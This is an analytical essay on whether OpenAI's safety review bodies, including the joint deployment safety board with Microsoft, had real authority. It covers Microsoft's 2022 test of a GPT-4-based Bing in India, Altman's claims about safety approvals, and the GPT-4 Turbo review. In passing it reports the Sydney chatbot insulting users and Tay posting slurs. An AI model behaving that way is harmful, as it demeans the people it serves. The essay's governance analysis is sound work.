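# The authority of OpenAI's deployment safety board and Safety and Security Committee

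## OpenAI's review bodies and what it means for them to have authority

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, has set up several bodies since 2021 to review powerful models for danger before people outside the company use them. It set up one of these, a joint board, with its partner Microsoft. The extent of the review bodies' influence became a public question partly because Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the joint board. A review body may have a charter, a chair and a list of powers but little effect on what the company does, or it may have considerable effect that outsiders cannot see.

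### Who runs OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This type of company must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides those of its shareholders.

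The Foundation controls the business through special voting rights rather than its shareholding. These rights let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sits on the Foundation's board, so he is one of the directors who oversee him. OpenAI describes the other directors as independent. Nearly all of them also sit on the board of the business. The exception at the time of the restructuring was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, who has a vote only at the Foundation and attends the other board as an observer. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, called the two boards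 virtually identical and added that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. The overlap is a matter of record, but the claim about deference is a journalist's judgement that the boards' formal structure can't confirm or refute.

Microsoft invests in OpenAI, supplies its computing and distributes its models. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had collaborated since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft built the models into products such as Bing Chat and offered them to other firms through its cloud service. An OpenAI model could therefore reach the public through either OpenAI or Microsoft, and OpenAI's managers ran only the first route.

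### The three review bodies

The deployment safety board (DSB) is the joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviews models above an agreed level of capability. It reviews them before their first release or their use in a product, and answers to both companies jointly.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security in the development and release of OpenAI's models. It is a committee of OpenAI's board (since 2025, the Foundation's board) and answers to that board. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member. In September the company rebuilt it without him, under Kolter. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) called the new version an "independent Board oversight committee". Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), later announced in *Personal statement on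 joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he would serve on the committee.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders, who assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around it and then advise "OpenAI Leadership". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that phrase as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The framework is the company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards must be in place before it goes ahead. It dates from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026.

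The staff group sits below Altman, the board committee sits above him, and the joint board sits partly outside OpenAI. A higher position may not mean more power.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". A review body has formal authority over the decisions that a charter, contract or policy entitles it to make, but real authority belongs to whoever actually makes them. In the paper's opening example, shareholders have little control over a company's board, senior executives may dominate the board, and those executives approve much of what the divisions propose with little scrutiny.

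Information separates the two kinds of authority in their account. In the model, a principal holds the formal right to choose a project, and an agent who works for her looks into the options. The paper's first example of such a pair is a board of directors and its management. There are at least three possible projects, which look alike to anyone who has not investigated. For each party, at least one project is so bad that they would rather do nothing than choose without information. Both then investigate, which takes effort. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E and the agent does so with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing.

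If the principal knows the facts, she picks her own favourite option, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. She keeps the formal right to refuse, but his proposal benefits her on average, while refusing gains her nothing and choosing without the facts could end in disaster. If neither knows the facts, nothing happens. The agent therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal knows the facts and e is the probability that the agent does.

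Suppose, for illustration, that a safety committee is the principal and the company's executives are the agent, with E = 0.3 and e = 0.9.

| Who knows the facts | Probability | Who in effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| Committee and executives | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | Committee |
| Committee only | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% | Committee |
| Executives only | 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% | Executives |
| Nobody | 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% | Nobody, and nothing goes ahead |

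The committee formally has the final say in every case, but it decides 30% of them. The executives decide 63%, and in the remaining 7% nobody knows enough to act. If the committee's chance of knowing the facts doubled to 0.6, the executives' share would fall to 36% without any change to the charter.

Whether this does any harm depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they favour the same project, and a project that only the agent favours is worth nothing to the principal. If the principal's own favourite is worth B to her, her expected gain, before the cost of investigating, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With the numbers above and α = 0.8, the committee gets about 80% of what it would get if it always knew the facts. With α = 0.2, it gets about 43%. Rubber-stamping therefore does little harm when the two sides mostly agree,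 but a company sets up a safety committee because it expects safety and commercial aims to conflict at some point, and rubber-stamping does more harm when they do.

E and e vary with circumstances. The principal looks harder when more is at stake and when she trusts the agent less, while the agent makes less effort if he expects her to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that give the agent real authority even though the principal keeps the formal right to decide. One is overload, because a principal with too many matters before her cannot learn much about any of them. Another is urgency. If a principal starts checking only when the proposal arrives, and loses profit with every day of delay, she will check briefly, or not at all if she trusts the agent enough. They note in a footnote that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to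 approve by that point. Splitting authority among several superiors can reduce the agent's real authority by adding people who might veto, but it can also increase it by letting him play them off against each other.

The model fits a safety committee imperfectly, partly because it understates the power an uninformed committee can have. As Aghion and Tirole themselves point out, an uninformed principal is powerless in the basic version only because even a proposal she would not have chosen does her no harm. If one possible project would hurt her, she can refuse every proposal until the agent gives her evidence she can verify that rules that project out. A safety committee is surely in that position, because an unsafe release is worse than no release. It can use this power without understanding an AI model as well as the engineers do, provided it has the right to refuse a release and is willing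 to keep refusing until someone proves that the release is safe.

In another respect, the model is too optimistic. In it, nothing happens when nobody knows the facts, because the agent also fears picking the bad project. An executive who is under pressure to ship and would lose little personally from a bad release may not share that fear, so the 7% of cases could end in a release.

Real authority is also hard to measure from outside. Counting how often the principal overrules the agent can mislead, because Aghion and Tirole warn that agents censor themselves. A manager who knows that a proposal will fail does not make it. Even without self-censorship, the count understates the principal's authority. In the example with α = 0.8, the committee decides 30% of cases but openly overrules the executives only when both know the facts and disagree, which is about 5% of cases (27% × 0.2). A committee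 that has never publicly blocked a release may be powerless, or it may be so effective that nobody brings it a bad plan. A bypass, in which someone takes a step that needed review without asking for the review or before it is complete, is easier to interpret, because it shows that the person thought they could skip the review and, on that occasion, could.

### Five questions for every case

*Which steps need review?* The committee can veto only the steps that must come before it. Microsoft wrote that review by the joint board came before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before release once a model reaches "High" capability, the level at which it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. It requires those safeguards during development too only at "Critical", the level at which a model could open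 up new kinds of severe harm. But before a model is released, staff train it, use it internally and perhaps try it on a few customers. Taking one of these steps without review is a bypass if the rules require review at that step, and otherwise exposes a gap in the rules. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened, because they need to know the rule as well as the event.

*Does the body learn the facts from anyone besides the people it reviews?* In the model, E is the committee's chance of knowing the facts, and executives have a reason to keep it low. With the illustrative numbers and α = 0.8, they can expect 87% of their best possible payoff when E is 0.3 and 84% when it is 0.6, so they lose by informing the committee even though the two sides agree four times out of five. A short or late briefing can keep E low without anyone lying. The framework gives the SSC a real power to require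 reports and information from OpenAI Leadership, but those reports come from the office whose decisions the committee is there to check. They help most where the committee can test them independently.

*Can it stop a step, or only advise?* The SAG can only advise. OpenAI says that Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so its members cannot hold up a release by withholding their opinion. Above Leadership, the board "may reverse a decision". This is a weaker power than approving decisions in advance. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent can start without permission and the principal can only step in afterwards. If stepping in is itself damaging, the principal will do so only when letting the decision stand would be worse. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on is far more disruptive than holding it back for a month. Which of these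 powers the SSC has in practice is disputed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, wrote that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right", including the right to halt a release, but outsiders can verify little of this.

*Who appoints and removes its members?* A reporting line consists of the people a body answers to and those who can appoint, overrule or remove its members. Aghion and Tirole treat the degree of agreement between a principal and her agent as given, but they note that she can raise it by choosing whom she hires. Executives who choose their own reviewers will also agree with them more often, and that agreement may reflect the selection more than the safety of the model. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members for one-year terms and may reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has to consider what leadership thinks.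 The SSC is further removed from leadership, because it belongs to the Foundation's board and Altman has no such power of appointment over it, although he is one of that board's directors.

*What happens to those who go around it?* In theory, a company can punish people for skipping a required review without discouraging anyone from building good models. Close supervision can stifle an agent's initiative when the right choice still has to be found. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases such as tax evasion or embezzlement, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and more checking produces better behaviour. Skipping a required review belongs with the second kind. In its framework, OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation and promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report proves true, but it names no penalty.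 Discipline is harder when two companies share a review body, because each can discipline only its own staff. If people at Microsoft go ahead without the joint board, OpenAI can complain to Microsoft or quarrel with it over their contract, but it cannot fire them.

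## The joint deployment safety board and Microsoft's 2022 test in India

The deployment safety board is older than OpenAI's other two review bodies, and OpenAI and Microsoft have told the public less about it. Most of the official description comes from a few paragraphs in Microsoft's submission to the British government on 26 October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety.

### The board on paper

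Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, when no law or outside commitment required such reviews. Models above certain capability thresholds need review before first release and before "downstream deployment", which presumably means use inside a product such as a search engine. The submission does not state the thresholds or define the phrase.

For each review, staff at the two companies document how they looked for risks in the model, how they measured them and what they did about them. Some of the evidence comes from adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and some comes from outside evaluators when the companies think that appropriate. The review also includes "model capability discovery", which means trying out a new model to learn what it can do, because developers can't tell this from its design. By October 2023, several models,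 including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

Microsoft then reviews the product on its own. A search engine can have content filters and a limit on conversation length, which nobody can test on the model alone. Difficult questions go to Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, chaired by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. On paper, a Microsoft product built on a powerful new OpenAI model therefore had to pass both a joint review with OpenAI and a separate review by Microsoft.

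Microsoft and OpenAI have not made public who sits on the joint board, how many votes each company has, or whether its decisions bind them both. The most important missing detail is what happens in a tie. Suppose the companies have equal votes and split evenly over releasing a Microsoft product. If a tie blocks the release until they agree, each company can veto the other's launches. If a tie leaves each company free to do as it thinks best, the board can only advise. What Microsoft told the British government fits either rule, and the companies may never have chosen one.

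Even without those details, the board's reliance on files from the companies' own teams is a clear weakness. If nobody submits a file, the board has nothing to refuse and may not know that anyone outside the companies is using the model.

### The test in India

Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India well before GPT-4 existed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor, a news site, that the company had begun testing the chat feature, code-named Sydney, there in late 2020 using "earlier models". Microsoft took an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 that same year, according to GeekWire, but the spokesperson did not say whose models Sydney used.

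The best evidence of what was happening in late 2022 is a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November, saying that Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the replies she posted, but found them similar to those American users received in February 2023. Another forum user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The support agent who handled the complaints seemed not to have heard of the test and asked whether they were about Bing.

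OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after that complaint. The forum post shows that the Indian test was already running by then, although Futurism, a technology news site, described it as coming shortly after ChatGPT. So Microsoft did not start the test in response to ChatGPT's success, but competition may have influenced the later launch.

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* soon published a disturbing conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the Indian forum posts. Microsoft confirmed to Fortune that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged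 that his team had missed some cases.

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the general public on 14 March 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI told people to take "great care" with the model because its limitations raised significant safety problems. If GPT-4 wrote the replies of 23 November, people in India were using it nearly four months before OpenAI's warning.

### Microsoft's changing account

Whether the test bypassed the joint board depends on which model Microsoft used, and Microsoft has given different accounts of that. An old chatbot running on Microsoft's own technology would not have needed the board's approval.

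In February 2023 Microsoft mentioned only earlier models, telling Digital Trends, another technology site, that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing more than a year before. Microsoft could have replaced the model behind the chatbot by November 2022 and kept the name. Its statement could therefore be accurate even if GPT-4 was in use by the end of 2022, but most readers would have concluded that the Indian users had used an older model.

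Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, gave a different account in June 2024. He was an organiser of an open letter in which current and former employees asked AI companies for more transparency and better whistleblower protection. He told *The New York Times* (in a report republished by the NZ Herald) that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said others had told him that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and by his account it then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

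Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's denial made the whole complaint look weak. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the technology newsletter Platformer's response to the open letter, presents the India test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, based on what "some employees believed" and contradicted by Microsoft. Its scepticism was reasonable at the time, and it acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might have kept the signatories from saying more.

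Shaw's mention of a predecessor is puzzling because Microsoft had told the British government seven months earlier that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for GPT-4. Perhaps the processes predate the board under its present name. If so, another group was responsible in November 2022, and its rules may have differed from those Microsoft described in 2023.

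Microsoft then dropped the denial. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that the company had confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India, and that the confirmation followed an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, which described a release in India without a completed safety review. That order of events is doubtful, because *The New Yorker* stated the missing review as fact and included no denial from Microsoft, although it printed other people's denials throughout the article. If the magazine had known only of Shaw's statement, it would normally have included it. Microsoft must have changed its position after Shaw's denial in June 2024, and may have done so soon after.

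Microsoft let its spokesman's false denial stand for almost two years, until a magazine published the story. If the company had corrected him within days, the denial could be seen as probably a mistake. The delay suggests that Microsoft either did not look into the matter or preferred not to say what it found.

Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, and that OpenAI's leadership did not know of it at the time. Both claims can be true only if the advice came from lower-level staff who did not tell the leadership about the test. They are also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account, in which the safety board learned of the test from users' experiences. Someone may have mixed in an older story. In June 2023, according to the Lokmat Times, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into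 Bing too early, and that Microsoft had gone ahead. That warning concerned the Bing chatbot in general.

Coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, also confused Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India with a separate dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later model from 2023, needed a safety review. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a news report from the trial, and The Next Web both placed the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in India. Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness about Microsoft's test in a separate question.

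### How firm the evidence is

| Claim | Who supports it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested Sydney in India before the 2023 launch | Microsoft, in statements to Semafor and others | Confirmed |
| The test was running on 23 November 2022 | The dated forum post, which Fortune described | Well documented, though nobody outside has authenticated the chatbot's replies |
| The test used GPT-4 | OpenAI employees' belief; Microsoft's confirmation, as Madhyamam reported it | Probably true, after an earlier denial |
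| Microsoft had no completed safety review | Kokotajlo, at second hand; *The New Yorker* | Testimony and reporting that agree |
| The safety board learned of the test from reports of odd behaviour and did not act | Kokotajlo, in the NZ Herald | One person's account |

The forum posts don't establish which model was running. Models less capable than GPT-4 can also produce hostile replies. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a far simpler chatbot, within a day because it was posting slurs on Twitter. The replies in India resembled those of February 2023, which suggests that the two versions of Sydney had something in common, but that could have been the model, Microsoft's instructions, or the examples it learned from.

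Even if Microsoft used GPT-4, it may not have been the version later released to the public. Developers keep adjusting a model for months after its main training, partly to make it refuse dangerous requests and behave better in conversation. *The New Yorker* called the version tested in India an early version of ChatGPT, which is even less specific because ChatGPT has run on many models. An early version would make the missing review more serious, since the developers would have had less time to find and correct its faults.

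The witnesses are also not fully independent of one another. *The New Yorker* quoted Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time of the test, who had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo. Both men thought that OpenAI was careless about safety, though that doesn't make them wrong. Microsoft's reported confirmation that it had used GPT-4 supports the part of Kokotajlo's story that Shaw had denied most firmly, but not the claims about what the safety board knew or what it did afterwards.

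### Whether the rule covered a small trial

Microsoft's submission required review before a powerful model's first release or downstream deployment. On a plain reading, this includes the Indian test, because Bing was a downstream product and the person who complained on the forum was a member of the public. A narrower reading would let a company avoid review for as long as it limited a release to a few thousand people and called it a test. Microsoft has not said how many people in India used this version.

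The Indian test may not have counted as a release that needed the board's review. Software companies constantly try new versions on a small share of their users, and the engineers who do this don't think of it as releasing a product. *The New York Times* described the board's task as reviewing models before companies "publicly released" them, which might leave room for a limited trial. The wording in Microsoft's submission also dates from a year after the test. Microsoft wrote that it was still learning from the process and refining it, so the rule may have been vaguer in November 2022. The Indian test may even have been one of the things the companies learned from.

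Shaw's denial doesn't help establish whether small trials were exempt, because a spokesman who believes that no OpenAI model was involved has no reason to argue that they were. The most useful evidence is that OpenAI staff who worked close to the process evidently thought it applied to tests like this one. Kokotajlo heard that Microsoft lacked an approval it should have had, and an employee who raised the matter with one of OpenAI's directors called it a breach.

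If they were right, Microsoft bypassed the review. If the rule did exempt small trials, nobody broke it, but the joint board had no say when people outside the companies first used a powerful new model. An exemption would reflect less badly on Microsoft but worse on the board, because its rules would have allowed such a test even if everyone followed them.

### Who could have stopped Microsoft

No regulator could have enforced the board's rules, so enforcement was up to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft told the British government that the companies had created the board "well ahead of regulation", and no one has pointed to a law that breaking its rules violated.

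OpenAI had some power over Microsoft, at least in principle, because Microsoft wanted its future models. OpenAI could have complained, insisted on new terms, or been slower to share the next model. But using that power would have been risky. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. In January of that year, Brad Smith sent Microsoft's directors a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, as GeekWire reported from the trial. An OpenAI executive who objected to a small test in India in November or December 2022 would have been confronting the company's main backer just before the $10 billion investment.

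The safety board would not have made the decision to confront Microsoft, because only OpenAI's managers could delay a model or reopen a contract. Whatever its formal authority, the safety board's authority over Microsoft depended in practice on whether OpenAI's executives would support it, and they had strong commercial reasons to keep the partnership friendly.

Microsoft's engineers may also have had a working copy of the model, which would have let them give users access without asking anyone at OpenAI to switch it on. The companies have not described their controls at the time, so this is only an inference, but it fits well with Kokotajlo's account that the safety board heard about the test from complaints. A joint board would be much stronger if neither company could run a new model for outside users until the board had released it.

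Microsoft was in the best position to enforce the joint review. It could discipline its own engineers, and it had a separate product review overseen by a council of senior people. Outsiders do not know whether the test in India went through that internal review. If it did not, a product team may have acted without permission, and Microsoft could have treated that like any other breach of its rules by employees. If it did, Microsoft's managers knew about the test and treated their own approval as sufficient. That would be harder to fix, because the managers who should have enforced the joint review would be the ones who decided it could wait.

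The council, which settled hard questions about responsible AI, had two chairs, both with other duties. One was Smith, who wrote the memo about the expected return on OpenAI. It is normal for senior executives to have both safety and commercial responsibilities, and it can help, since a safety council without powerful members is easy to ignore. But it meant that everyone with the power to discipline a Microsoft team had an interest in the product's success.

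### What followed

Neither company has announced a penalty or a change to the board's rules as a result of the test. Hilton said that it "just was kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam took this to be about the incident, which would mean that OpenAI ignored a breach after it happened. But Hilton may have meant the review, which would mean that Microsoft ignored a requirement beforehand. Kokotajlo's account supports both readings.

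How much the board could have done after the test depends on when it learned of it, and Kokotajlo did not give a date. The Indian complaints were on the forum from late November. If they alerted the board, it had about two months to ask for a delay before the February launch. If the board learned only from American press coverage in February, the new Bing was already famous, and stopping it would have meant withdrawing a product that Microsoft had just presented as a challenge to Google. Shaw's claim that a predecessor of the board approved the early 2023 release complicates this account, because it would mean the reviewers considered the launch and agreed to it rather than simply failing to object.

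Kokotajlo said more broadly that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. His example, the India test, shows that one launch went ahead before review, but not how often that happened. Kokotajlo worked on governance and on forecasts of AI progress, and he did not claim to have sat on the board or seen its files. He might not have been able to tell whether a two-week delay came from the board or from engineers running late. A board can also influence a model without delaying it, if developers fix problems early because they know the review is coming.

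Still, his impression deserves some weight. He was inside the company at the time, he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and Microsoft's denial seems to have been wrong on the one point that outsiders could check. Either company could easily answer him by naming a release that the board had held back or changed. Microsoft had a good opportunity to do so in its submission to the British government. It wrote there that the companies had used the process for several models, but gave no example of the process having altered anything.

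In Microsoft's defence, no serious harm from the Indian test has come to light, and an insulting chatbot is much less serious than the dangers that led the companies to create a safety board. There is also a good argument for small trials, because laboratory testers can't imagine everything that ordinary people will type, and a fault does less damage among a few users than after a worldwide launch. Microsoft described its gradual release of Bing Chat as a way to correct problems before more people had access. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead urged Microsoft and OpenAI to test their products more cautiously in the lab first.

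The argument for small trials holds only if the company studies what its users report, and Microsoft evidently did not. A user described the chatbot's hostility on Microsoft's own forum in November, but the support agent did not understand what she was talking about, and in February the executive responsible still believed that nobody had complained. Microsoft had missed the fault that would embarrass it most, and American users then encountered the same behaviour. An outside reviewer might have caught the fault by asking to see the complaints before the wider launch, and a joint board was well placed to do this.

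The lack of harm is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody could have known beforehand how an unreviewed model would behave, which is the reason for reviewing it. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify about nonprofit governance, made a similar point about the separate GPT-4 Turbo dispute. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, he said that a nonprofit's board could not accept a skipped safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was working from facts that Musk's side had asked him to assume, and he was speaking about a chief executive's duty to directors, so his opinion does not apply directly to Microsoft, but the reasoning does. A test that caused no harm shows very little about whether it would be safe to skip the review again.

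The strongest argument for the board is that people at OpenAI noticed the missing review. They knew it should have taken place, they had a word for its absence, and some of them were still talking about it years later. A rule that existed only for show is unlikely to have caused that reaction. The board also allowed an employee who was worried about the Indian test to object that a required step was missing. Without the board, the employee could have said only that the test seemed too early, and Microsoft could have replied that it disagreed.

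The objection had to reach someone who could act on it. The joint board had no evident way to punish Microsoft, and OpenAI's managers had reasons not to try. OpenAI's directors could have pressed the managers if they had known about the test. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a meeting of OpenAI's board at which Altman had not mentioned it.

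## What Altman told directors and Murati about safety approvals

OpenAI's directors held that meeting in December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and how they learned of the release had already given them a reason to be wary. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director, said in an interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, also a director then, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Reuters, carried by The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*).

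### The December 2022 meeting

Altman told the directors that a safety panel, the joint board with Microsoft, had approved a number of features planned for GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and, according to *The New Yorker*, found that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One was a version of GPT-4 that would work as a personal assistant. The other was fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Fine-tuning worries safety reviewers because the extra training can weaken the refusals that the developer built in.

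The exact count comes from Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, reports that Altman claimed approval for three "somewhat controversial" enhancements and that Toner later learned the panel had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on Hagey's reporting, gives the same numbers. *The New Yorker* gave no total, but it named two unapproved features, which is consistent with Hagey's count. Coverage of the 2026 trial, in which Toner testified by video, gave no different count.

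Hagey and the magazine probably relied on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be. The claim concerns what the panel's files contained on a particular date, which would make it unusually easy to test, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published those files.

Altman may have made an honest mistake. He could have confused encouragement from reviewers with formal approval, or assumed that a favourable review of GPT-4 covered whatever OpenAI built on it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, a report on the *New Yorker* article, notes that he disputes or does not recall several of the events the article describes. But a mistake would have misled the directors as much as a lie, because they would have believed that a review was finished when most of it was not.

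Altman's silence about Microsoft's test in India is harder to judge, because no public account establishes whether he had learned of it by the day of the meeting. He had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard of it only because an employee took her aside as she left and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, which goes further than the evidence. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test at the time. Either Altman kept a serious matter from the people who oversaw him, or the directors were relying for information on someone who knew less about the breach than one of his employees did.

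### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023. Before then, Altman discussed the model's safety review with Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer. She described the conversation under oath in a video deposition, which Musk's lawyers played to the jury on 6 May 2026.

Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). News reports of the deposition refer only to a new model, but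 *The New Yorker* and Hagey both identify it as GPT-4 Turbo.

According to *The New Yorker*, Murati checked with Kwon over Slack, the company's messaging system, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. A representative of OpenAI, where Kwon is still an executive, told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

OpenAI's answer has some merit, because a cheaper version of a model that the joint board had already reviewed might not have needed another full review. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the directors were right to dismiss Altman, wrote that skipping the joint board in this case "was not crazy". He objected instead to what Altman had said about the lawyers.

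But if there was a good case for skipping the review, Altman could have made it to Murati in his own name. She was an expert on the risks and at least as well placed as he was to judge how much GPT-4 Turbo differed from GPT-4, so she could have argued with him. By citing the legal department, Altman turned a judgement about risk into a legal question outside her expertise. A chief technology officer is much less likely to argue with the general counsel about what the company's rules or its agreement with Microsoft require.

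The testimony does not establish that Altman meant to deceive Murati. Her conversation with Kwon showed that Altman's statement was wrong, but not why. He may have misheard Kwon, taken a passing remark for a decision, or invented the claim. According to several headlines, Murati had accused Altman of lying. That is a natural reading of her "no", but it goes further than the question, which was about her own understanding.

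Reports also conflict over whether the joint board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. AI Directory reported that Murati made sure the model went through the board anyway. Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, told an expert witness to assume that Altman had released it without a safety review, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Murati is a much more reliable source, since she was responsible for the technology and was speaking under oath, while Molo was setting out what he hoped to prove. If she is right, the model was reviewed, and she prevented a bypass that the mistaken assurance could have caused.

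It is unclear what the board concluded or whether it asked for any changes. Its approval may not have meant much at that stage. Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reported that Toner described the board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner also compared building AI models to alchemy, because developers have no settled way to test whether a model is safe.

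Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. This sworn denial of the general charge doesn't explain what he said to Murati or where he got the idea that the lawyers had cleared the model.

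### Why the checks worked

In December 2022 Toner asked for documents, and in 2023 Murati asked the colleague whose opinion Altman had cited. Neither check took much effort, but Toner's worked only because the safety board had kept a record of its decisions, and Murati's only because that colleague was willing to contradict Altman in writing.

Nothing in the accounts of either episode suggests that a routine procedure would have caught the error. The joint board apparently did not send its decisions to OpenAI's directors, who heard about them from Altman, whose plans the joint board was reviewing. No one from the legal department told Murati directly whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review. If Toner and Murati had believed Altman, the directors would have kept thinking that the joint board had approved all three features, and OpenAI might have released GPT-4 Turbo without sending it to the joint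 board.

Toner insisted on evidence she could verify, which is the one power Aghion and Tirole leave to an uninformed principal. A chief executive's word that a safety panel has approved a feature is not such evidence, although it sounds like it. It may be worse than silence, because a director who has heard nothing knows she still has to ask. Toner treated the assurance as a claim for Altman to support, and the documents gave her an independent source.

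The GPT-4 Turbo episode also raises the question of who decides whether a model needs review. If the joint board reviews only the models people send it, whoever decides that a model falls outside the rules can exempt it. By Murati's account, the answer depended on what OpenAI's lawyers thought, and she learned their view through Altman. It would be safer if the joint board decided which models to review and staff had to notify it of every new model, including those they considered too minor to need review.

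The public also knows only about the false assurances that someone checked. If people asked for proof of one assurance in four, chosen at random, two discovered errors would suggest about eight in all, six of them unnoticed. If they checked four in five, two discoveries would suggest a total of two or three. The true rate of checking is unknown, and the checks aren't random. People are more likely to ask about claims that seem doubtful, so false assurances that sound plausible are the most likely to go unnoticed.

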